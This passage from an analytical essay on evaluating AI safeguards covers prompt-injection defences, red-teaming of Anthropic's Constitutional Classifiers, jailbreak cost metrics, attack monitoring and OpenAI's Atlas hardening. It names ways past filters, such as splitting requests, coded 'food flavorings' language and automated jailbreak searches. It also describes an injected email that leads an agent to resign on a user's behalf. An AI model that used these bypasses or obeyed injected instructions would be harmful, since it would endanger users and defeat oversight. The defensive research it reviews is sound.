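The rule of three is valid here because the defender draws the noise at random and the attacker can't influence it. If 1,000 fresh noisy copies all get the same answer, then q is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and z(q) is about 2.75. With σ = 0.5, R is about 1.37. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, turning one grey-scale pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, so the guarantee covers it. Blurring a logo might change 10,000 pixels by 0.1 each, which is a change of length 10 and far outside the guarantee.

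The classifier has to run 1,000 times for each picture. The noise also hides detail the classifier needs, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. More noise increases R but hides more detail. The method is poorly suited to defending against prompt injection, because an attacker can add whole paragraphs to an email and doesn't need to keep the change small.

### Guarantees from restricting the system

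For assistants, a more promising approach is to accept that the model may be fooled and use ordinary program code to limit the consequences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups, in which the attacker tried to extract secrets from the model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A simple program that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The attacks weren't random draws, so the rule of three can't be used to put the leak rate below 0.02%. The check is also suited to secrets that the programmers know in advance, but they can't list every harmful sentence a model might write.

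Other designs control an assistant's actions. One, called CaMeL, works out the steps from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. It labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and ordinary code checks these labels before every action. If the user asks for a summary of today's email, the plan contains no step for sending mail, and an instruction hidden in a message can't add one.

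Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) review these designs in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as much text, so it probably cost nearly three times as much to run, which seems reasonable for an assistant that can make payments.

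The guarantee depends on correct labels. If a user pastes a paragraph from a malicious web page, the system treats that text as the user's own words. The guarantee covers only actions, so a hidden instruction can still distort a summary. CaMeL's developers showed two ways information could leak indirectly, one of them through the errors a program produces.

Some tasks also require the assistant to act on untrusted text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment to match. An attacker who can edit the notice can change the amount, and a system that ignored the notice couldn't do the task. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the payment, but people who have to approve many actions a day may stop reading the requests.

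Designs that restrict actions have had little adaptive testing. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every action against a set of rules. With a small open model, a standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This lower rate suggests that the adaptive attack was weak, and the worst-case success rate is still at least 4.2%. With Progent, the assistant also completed 27% of its tasks, down from 45%, and called the language model about 15 times as often. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and they present the results as preliminary.

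Progent doesn't offer quite the same guarantee as CaMeL, because a language model writes and updates its rules. Ordinary code enforces them strictly, but an attacker who gets the model to write a bad rule no longer has to get past the check. A company choosing such a design should concentrate its adaptive tests on the parts that still depend on a model's judgement.

### How strong should the attacker be?

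Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. A product team might reasonably object that nobody will spend a week and use many computers to make its assistant forward one email. The phishers who blurred logos in 2022 spent a few minutes. Attackers on a real product may also face query limits and account bans, and may never see the scores that guided some of the laboratory attacks.

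Some evidence supports this objection. On Hofer and colleagues' limited budgets, automated attacks succeeded only about 5% of the time against GPT-5, and attacks developed on small public models didn't work on it. Carlini and colleagues also accept that a threat model needs reasonable limits, since no defence can stop an attacker who is free to rewrite the model.

The attacks on the 12 defences took much less effort than the objection suggests. The search attack was limited to 800 queries per scenario, and successful attacks needed a median of 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has, as with good encryption, but not because breaking it takes a day on hardware that anyone can rent.

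Query limits may also be less of an obstacle for prompt injection than they seem. An attacker can open an account with the same email assistant, send it test messages for as long as the company allows, and then send victims only the version that works. Finding that version may take a lot of effort for a single email, but quite little per victim if the attacker can reuse it against thousands of people.

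The product team's objection is a good reason to put a budget in the threat model, whether in money, queries or hours of skilled work, but it doesn't justify a static test. If T(B) is the set of attacks that someone could find with budget B, the test should report the worst-case rate over T(B) for several values of B. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest attacker beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries, and in 34% with the full 320.

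Calculating attack success rates from a single attempt is risky. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A customer who saw only the 4.7% figure would not know that attackers succeeded more often than not when given a hundred attempts. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The real figure is much lower, probably because some tasks are far harder to attack than others.

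The budget also has to match what the company can enforce. A company that relies on a result for 150 queries must be able to stop the same person from opening a second account and making another 150.

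## Measuring the effort needed to break a live defence

Skilled attackers with enough time have so far broken nearly every safeguard around a language model. Measuring how much skilled work it takes to break a defence, and how much the defence inconveniences ordinary users, is therefore more useful than asking whether it can be broken. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on both for Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

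### What to count

Hours per discovered weakness is the total time spent on testing divided by the number of weaknesses found. Time to first discovery is how long the quickest successful attacker took. Suppose 100 people each spend 20 hours attacking a filter, and only one of them breaks it, after 10 hours. Hours per discovered weakness is then 2,000, and time to first discovery is 10 hours. The first measure is a better guide to what a crowd of amateurs will find, and the second is a better guide to what one talented person can do.

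A filter that refuses every request can't be broken, but it makes the product unusable. So a company also has to count false positives, the harmless requests that the filter refuses, preferably on real traffic because invented test questions may differ from what customers ask. The filter also needs extra computing power, measured as a percentage of what the model uses without it.

### How the filters learn

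*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained the first version of the classifiers. They began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote many requests and answers in each category. Other programs translated them, reworded them or turned them into known kinds of jailbreak. The researchers added harmless material and trained two language models on the whole collection to act as filters. If a new threat appears, engineers can edit the list and generate new examples.

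The input filter judges the user's prompt. The output filter has a harder job, because users see the answer while the model is still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the filter estimates

p(the whole answer is harmful | the answer so far)

and stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. It can't take back what the user has already seen. A lower threshold stops attacks earlier but also cuts off more harmless answers.

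Sharma and colleagues tried the filters on a sample of prompts from human testers. About 14% of these attacks succeeded when Claude had only its refusal training. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without filters, probably because the testers had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer much use.

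### A prototype that refused too much

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, recruiting them through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden requests of a given kind. Such a method is especially dangerous because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert would need reliable help with most of them.

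The testers received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of technical details. About 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions.

The researchers estimate that this took 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417), which is why they advertise "over 3,000". They calculated the hours from usage logs and adjusted them using testers' reports of their working time, so the true figure may be lower.

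One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. It worked because a programming error let the answer continue for up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues excluded this report because the filter had recognised the harmful text. That is reasonable for judging the filter, but the attack would have succeeded in a live product.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Nearly all of those refusals would be to people who wanted nothing dangerous, so the prototype could not be sold as a product.

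Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version with a longer list of harmless topics, new thresholds and smaller filters. It covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, an increase too small to be statistically significant. It increased computation by 23.7%. When the team trained the improved filters on the prototype's wider range of weapons, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic.

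The improved version had a low refusal rate and blocked over 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for Claude without filters. But the human testers had not attacked it. They had spent their thousands of hours on an earlier version that refused too much.

### A week in public

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its Constitutional Classifiers defence that covered chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on its website, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

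The rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, or one per 1,850 if the borderline case counts. A team of two found the clear case. Neither member can have worked more than the 168 hours in a week, and both probably worked much less.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in a live product it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix any weakness those people found. Both points are fair, but the second applies only if a company does this monitoring and repair.

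### Cheaper filters

Anthropic then published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reports that further testing had revealed two ways past the old filters. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them back together. They could also make the model answer in coded language, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the output filter did not flag the answer.

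These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under another. A successful jailbreak may therefore give an attacker worse help than an unguarded model would. Cunningham and colleagues still consider the weakness serious, because attackers can probably find tricks that do less damage to the answers.

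Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", a filter that evaluates each answer together with the prompt that produced it. This made coded answers easier to catch but needed 50% more computation than the old pair of filters. To save computation, the team built a two-stage cascade in which a lightweight filter checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. A false alarm from the first filter therefore leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

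In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one openly available model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

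The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter. The system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the filter at 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the probe and filter tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

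| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk weaknesses | Computation (old filters = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline claim of 40 times less computation compares the final version with the exchange classifier, which used the most computation of the four. Compared with the old pair, the final version uses about 29 times less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

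The same summary describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small sample in the 2025 paper. The newer implementation of the old filters refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final version refused about a third less than that, but slightly more than the cascade without a probe.

The 0.05% comes from a month-long "shadow deployment", in which the filters judged real traffic in the background. At that rate, they would refuse 500 of every million requests, though some of the requests they flagged may have been real attacks. The refusals probably aren't spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. A chemist may therefore find the product much more annoying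 than the average user does.

### What 1,700 hours of testing can show

The paper's abstract mentions over 1,700 hours of red teaming. Cunningham and colleagues assign all 1,736 hours to the last of the four versions, and count the effort on the other three in attempts. Those three received 88% of the roughly 1.7 million attempts.

The testers found one high-risk weakness in the final version, and it took 30 hours to discover. None found a universal jailbreak, even when an answer had to contain only half the detail an unguarded model would give.

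Cunningham and colleagues call this the most robust version they tested. That may be true, but the testers found so few high-risk weaknesses that luck could explain the difference. If this version were as weak as the old pair of filters, they would expect to find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the cascade without a probe, they would find one or none nearly half the time.

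The 30-hour figure is also less impressive than it looks. It was the longest time to first discovery of any version, but the fastest of 13 successful attacks will usually be faster than a single successful attack. Between versions, the team also changed the prizes, some of the questions and the model behind the filters.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of discovery is 3/1,700 per hour, or about one per 570 hours of similar effort. That is about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person, or two weeks for a team of seven. Testers found one high-risk weakness, so for weaknesses of that kind the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 and the bound is about one per 370 hours.

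This calculation assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, whoever is working and whatever they have already learned. But an expert's fiftieth hour is probably far more likely to succeed than a beginner's first. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers, that the testers reported everything they found, and that the filters will stay the same, though an update can close old holes or open new ones.

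The number of hours is an estimate. Cunningham and colleagues divided the usage logs into five-minute blocks and counted those with activity, so a script left running overnight could add hours when nobody was working. The testers averaged 114 attempts an hour, which suggests that some used scripts. If they worked only half the estimated hours, the bound would be one universal jailbreak per 290 hours.

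### Who checked?

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which built the filters. The attackers were mostly outsiders, but Anthropic chose the questions, set the prizes, graded the answers and estimated the hours. Cunningham and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2026, so independent reviewers have examined it. But reviewers rarely have the means to repeat an experiment of this size.

A footnote in the same paper shows how much the choice of tester matters. In the paid programme, 569,000 attempts on the cascade without a probe produced no universal jailbreak whose answers matched those of an unguarded model, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

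The UK government's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. The report also compares attacks on two unnamed models, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but breaking the newer model's took over seven hours and required a new method.

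That is a roughly fortyfold improvement, but seven hours is only a day's work. The seven-hour figure doesn't contradict the bound of one per 570 hours, because the institute may have tested a different system and its specialists are far more skilled than the average participant in a public programme. A company worried about a few experts should give more weight to the seven-hour figure.

Protection also varies by topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) says that breaking the defences took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. If a company publishes only the figure for its best-protected topic, customers may think the whole product is equally hard to break. They also can't assume that a more capable model is safer, since the institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance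 to attack.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures effort in money. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes running the same search for universal jailbreaks on four leading models. The search combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen with expert help. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

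FAR.AI concludes that a universal jailbreak for either of those two models would cost more than $14,200. This conclusion is too strong because, by the rule of three, an unsuccessful $14,200 search is compatible with an average cost as low as about $4,700. FAR.AI also used only published methods, so someone with a new technique might pay less, and it accepts that passing its test doesn't make a model secure. The test is much better evidence about the two models that failed, because anyone with a few hundred dollars and the same tools could presumably break them too.

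### When a repair causes more refusals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got past the filters and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' findings, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July.

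Anthropic considers this a minor jailbreak, since several less capable models could do the same things. It sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. It says the Amazon researchers reached only this "safety margin". It also says that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the old and new filters were extraordinarily strong, but it doesn't give hours of testing or success rates.

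Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which affects programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say how many more requests it flags. To reduce the harm, Anthropic tells users when it has blocked a request and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users whose harmless requests are flagged get a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer.

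Another safeguard on Fable 5, which restricted help with developing advanced language models, was originally hidden from users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made it visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the filters. Hidden filters make false positives harder to measure, because users can't report mistakes they don't know about.

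Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale would score how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people can get hold of it. The last criterion covers how easily others can reuse a published jailbreak, which hours of testing don't measure.

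Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, researchers reported a fully automated attack that had developed universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Hours of skilled work are a poor measure of such an attack, since a program can keep trying unattended. But the search set off the filters many times before it succeeded, so the company might have noticed it by looking for patterns across many requests.

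## Monitoring a defence after release

Monitoring can make a breakable defence much more useful, because when an attacker has to fail many times before succeeding, the company has many chances to notice the attack. But much of what companies call monitoring would not help them notice it.

### What counts as monitoring for attacks

Most monitoring of machine-learning systems looks for drift, an ordinary change in the data that can make a model out of date. Feature drift is a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), and concept drift is a change in the correct answer for a given input, P(Y | X). *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop, and the right response depends on the cause. If a marketing campaign has temporarily brought in older shoppers, the engineer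 should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining, and if a fault has corrupted the data, it needs repair.

Monitoring for drift can miss attacks. Attackers search for inputs that the model gets wrong, and there may be too few of these to change the overall mix of inputs. A hundred hostile requests among 10 million, for example, are only 0.001% of traffic. A company could therefore see no drift all year even if attackers got past its filter every day. For this reason, Rao and colleagues separate functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended, from security monitoring, which looks for attacks and misuse.

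A filter counts only the attacks it recognises, so a company can't rely on it alone to monitor attacks. Suppose the filter on an email assistant blocks 300 messages a day in May and 100 a day in June. Attackers may have given up, or they may have found a phrasing that the filter misses. The company needs evidence from outside the filter to find out which.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six stages: defining what to watch, observing it, detecting problems, notifying someone, analysing the cause and responding. A company that keeps complete logs but never reads them has stopped at observing, the second stage. The logs are still useful after an attack, when the company has to work out what the attacker took and perhaps report the incident.

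### Why accuracy figures miss attacks

A company can calculate a model's accuracy only if it knows the correct answers, and in a live product these often arrive late or never. Fifteen of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed mention this problem. Sometimes the company's own action prevents it from learning the answer. When a filter blocks a suspicious email, for example, nobody learns whether the assistant would have followed the instructions in it.

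Even with perfect labels, attacks would be hard to detect from overall accuracy. If 10 million requests included 100 hostile ones and all 100 succeeded, accuracy would fall by only 0.001 percentage points, probably far less than it varies from one day to the next.

A successful evasion also looks normal. The analysts who worked with the phishing detector that struggled with blurred logos never saw a page that had fooled it completely. If an attacker gets an email assistant to forward a confidential contract, the log entry may look like all the others, because the assistant forwards messages for its users all day.

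Companies rely on indirect signs of attack, such as a change in the filter's scores or a second model's output. These can be useful, but unless someone checks them against cases whose true answer is known, the company cannot tell whether they are related to attacks.

### Five thousand alarms a day

Hostile requests are usually rare, which makes even a very accurate detector produce mostly false alarms. Let b be the share of requests that are hostile, t the share of hostile requests that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Then:

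share of alarms that are real = (t × b) / (t × b + f × (1 − b))

In an invented example, an assistant receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile requests and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 99 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are real.

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, the company needs 53 people working eight-hour days, and they will spend 98% of their time on harmless requests. Catching every attack would add only one true alarm a day. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.005% would leave about 500 false alarms a day, and 17% of alarms would be real. So the company should probably focus on reducing false positives, although people tend to advertise the catch rate.

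Published detectors often have much higher false positive rates. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, report a detector that caught up to 100% of adversarial queries with a false positive rate of at most 6%. A 6% rate may be acceptable for a small service, but if 6% of individual requests set off an alarm in the invented example, the company would have about 600,000 false alarms a day.

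### What a second check gains

The usual remedy is to send every alarm to a slower, more careful check before anyone acts on it, as Anthropic's cascade of filters does. Suppose the second check confirms 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. About 94 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. Each day, the analysts have 194 alarms to review instead of 5,099, but the company misses about five more attacks.

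This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, but they may not. Two language models may wrongly flag the same chemistry question as dangerous for the same reason. If the second check confirmed 20% of the false alarms, 1,000 would remain, and only about 9% of the remaining alarms would be real.

Attackers cause a worse problem because they choose their inputs. In this arrangement, an alarm reaches an analyst only if both checks flag the request, so an attacker has to beat only one of them. The 95% figure describes the attacks the company tested. If an attacker finds a phrasing that the second check always accepts, the company will catch no attacks that use it, however good its first detector is.

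The company could instead raise an alarm when either check flags a request. If the two checks missed attacks independently, only 1% × 5%, or one attack in 2,000, would get past both. But the second check would have to run on all 10 million requests, and if it wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would produce 200,000 false alarms a day. The figure of one in 2,000 is also unreliable, because an attacker can keep searching for a phrasing that gets past both models, and models trained on similar text may well share a weakness.

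A second check that uses different evidence should be harder to beat. For example, ordinary code could check whether the assistant has just sent a file to an address the user has never written to, and rewording the attack would not change the result.

### Patterns in queries

An attacker refining an input often sends many similar versions of it, and the Blacklight detector looks for this similarity. Comparing every pair of queries exactly would take too long, so detectors use an approximation. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker can craft queries that are very close but appear different under the approximation. They add randomness to the comparison to make this harder. They also examine how the classifier's scores change from one query to the next, because the scores change in related ways during an attack. This helps distinguish an attacker from someone who has uploaded ten photographs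 of the same cat.

Query-pattern detectors miss attackers who don't need many queries. A phisher who blurs a logo once and publishes the page sends nothing that looks like a search, and neither does someone who developed an attack on a different system. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), which covers attempts to copy a model by querying it, warns that these detectors work well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail against attackers who imitate ordinary users.

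### Linking accounts

A company can detect some attacks only by looking at several accounts or conversations together. In an operation Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used its coding assistant against about thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for attacks spread across accounts. First, a language model that reads one conversation at a time gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, another language model reads those requests together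 and decides whether they belong to one attack. For example, five requests that each score 0.4 might not look suspicious separately, but their total of 2 could exceed the threshold.

The team tested the monitor on simulated traffic, in which AI agents spread cybersecurity exercises over several accounts. It caught these attacks after about 30% fewer attacker steps than an ordinary monitor did, and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The researchers then spent two months attacking it with full knowledge of how it worked, and improved it. To their surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak on different accounts.

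This is promising, but the simulated traffic contained only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every hostile one, compared with about 100,000 harmless requests in the invented example. Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. In a real product, a group of similar requests might also come from 30 students doing the same security homework. The monitor would presumably miss an attacker who needs only one request or who sends half of the tasks to another company's model.

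In a prompt injection attack, the harmful activity comes from the victim's account, so suspending that account punishes the wrong person. The attacker may still have practised on their own account first. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes automated monitors that can sometimes catch people testing attacks on the company's platform before they use them on anyone, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

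### Planted attacks

A company can also test its defence by sending known attacks through the live product at random times. It sends them from accounts it controls to test mailboxes, so that nobody is harmed if they succeed, and then checks whether the filter flagged them and whether an analyst responded. This is the only monitoring signal for which the company knows the correct answer in advance. If an update accidentally disconnects the filter, the next planted attack will reveal it.

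Like any static test set, planted attacks can show that the company's system has changed but not that the attackers have. Suppose the filter catches 90% of planted attacks, and analysts confirm 90 real attacks a day. Dividing 90 by 0.9 gives an estimate of 100 real attacks a day, which could be much too low because the attacks that get through are likely to be the ones that least resemble the planted ones.

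Naveed and colleagues similarly recommend testing monitors against past incidents or deliberately introduced faults. The faults they list include corrupted data, failing infrastructure and incorrect use of tools, but not a person trying to avoid detection. They also describe systematic testing of monitors as an unsolved problem.

### Reports from outsiders

Users sometimes notice attacks that the company's own monitoring misses, but their reports favour attacks with visible effects. A user whose assistant sends a resignation letter to their boss is likely to complain, but one whose assistant quietly forwards their tax documents may never find out. The most damaging attacks may therefore be under-reported, because thieves may try hardest to hide them.

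Bounties give skilled outsiders a reason to look for weaknesses and report them. OpenAI pays for new prompt injection techniques if the researcher shows how they could realistically expose users' data. Under that rule, someone who finds a technique that only distorts a summary may earn nothing, so the company might not hear about it. A criminal may also earn more from using an attack than from reporting it. A month without reports could mean that the defence is strong, or that the bounty is too small to attract skilled researchers.

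### Reading a sample

People can also read requests that no detector has flagged. This can reveal attacks that nobody anticipated, but a random sample is nearly useless when attacks are rare. Suppose the filter lets through all 100 attacks in 10 million requests. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

Reviewers can do much better by choosing which requests to read. Naveed and colleagues suggest concentrating on uncertain cases, disagreements between monitors and high-risk decisions. Suppose the assistant sent something to a new address in 20,000 of the day's 10 million requests, and these include all 100 attacks. Reading 600 of the 20,000 gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one attack. But this selection would miss attackers who wanted something else, such as a payment to a familiar supplier with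 a changed account number. A small random sample is also sensible, mainly to catch filter faults that affect a large share of traffic.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. A request that is part of a larger attack may look innocent to a reviewer for the same reason it looks innocent to a filter.

### The people who read the alarms, and the people they read about

Analysts who see 50 harmless requests for every attack will probably start to dismiss alarms too quickly, a problem known as alert fatigue. If they wrongly dismissed 30% of the true alarms, they would act on only 69 of the 99 attacks that a detector catches in a day. Leest and colleagues attribute much alert fatigue to thresholds that engineers set without knowing enough about what is normal for the product. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources report problems with alarms or thresholds.

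A company can reduce its analysts' workload by grouping alarms that seem to come from the same attacker and reviewing the most dangerous ones first, such as a suspicious payment before a suspicious summary. But an attacker who learns how alarms are prioritised could trigger many urgent false alarms and carry out the real attack while the analysts are busy.

Each false alarm may also invade someone's privacy. In the invented example, analysts would read about 5,000 harmless requests a day, some containing medical questions or private letters, to find 99 attacks. The evidence of a prompt injection is often in the victim's mail. Linking accounts requires the company to keep information about many people who have done nothing wrong.

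Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to review system logs while protecting privacy, and Rao and colleagues list this among the barriers to every kind of monitoring. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can still identify someone. Sharing logs as evidence is also difficult, because they may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them.

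I think a company should still monitor an assistant that can empty a bank account, despite the privacy concerns, because users would lose far more privacy to a successful attacker than to an analyst. But those concerns are a good reason to begin with signals that don't require reading private text, such as planted attacks and checks on where the assistant sends data. The company can then let analysts read a conversation only when several signals indicate an attack, and delete other conversations after a short time. It should also tell its users that it does this.

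### Few monitoring methods have live tests

Naveed and colleagues looked for evidence that methods for monitoring live machine-learning systems work. Of their 94 sources, 37 were academic publications and 57 were other material, mostly websites for commercial and open-source tools. Sixteen sources reported on practice or its difficulties, and the other 78 presented a method or tool.

| Evidence that the method or tool works | Sources |
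|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

These numbers are worse than they look because the review excluded methods that had been tested only on benchmarks and had no evidence of real-world use. Laboratory prototypes therefore can't explain why only nine of the 78 had a live evaluation. However, 42 of the 45 sources without an evaluation were outside the academic literature, and a company may have tested its product without publishing the results. Some of the websites reported how many teams used a tool or how many predictions it had processed, but those figures don't show whether the tool caught anything.

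The review covers attackers in much less detail. It divides what companies monitor into 15 properties and places hostile inputs under "safety", along with toxic answers and policy breaches. Its search terms included "drift detection" and "anomaly detection" but no word for attacks or security, so it may have missed work on them. None of the 19 challenges it lists is about attackers who try to avoid detection.

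Naveed and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers as one example of a live evaluation. But Anthropic used real traffic only to count refusals, and its evidence that the filters stopped attacks came from tests. So even this example doesn't show how well a company can detect real attackers in a live product.

Some of the review's other findings probably also apply to attacks. Methods were much better at raising alarms than at explaining them, and the difficulty sources mentioned most often was finding the cause of a problem. No source covered the whole system. This matters for prompt injection, because an attack may enter through a retrieved document, mislead the model and do its damage through a tool. A company that monitors only the model's answers would see only part of the attack.

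The methods that did respond automatically mostly blocked content or retrained the model. Retraining on recent data is a reasonable response to drift, but it can be dangerous when an attacker has supplied some of the data. Attackers have tried to exploit this by poisoning Gmail's spam filter.

### OpenAI's response loop for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a company repeatedly attacking and repairing a released assistant. The ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent that can read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The account describes how OpenAI looks for new attacks on this agent and uses them to improve it.

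The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for successful attacks. It writes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker can revise and retest the instruction several times before settling on a final version. Criminals can't see the agent's private reasoning, so OpenAI hopes that its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

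In one attack it found, a malicious email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

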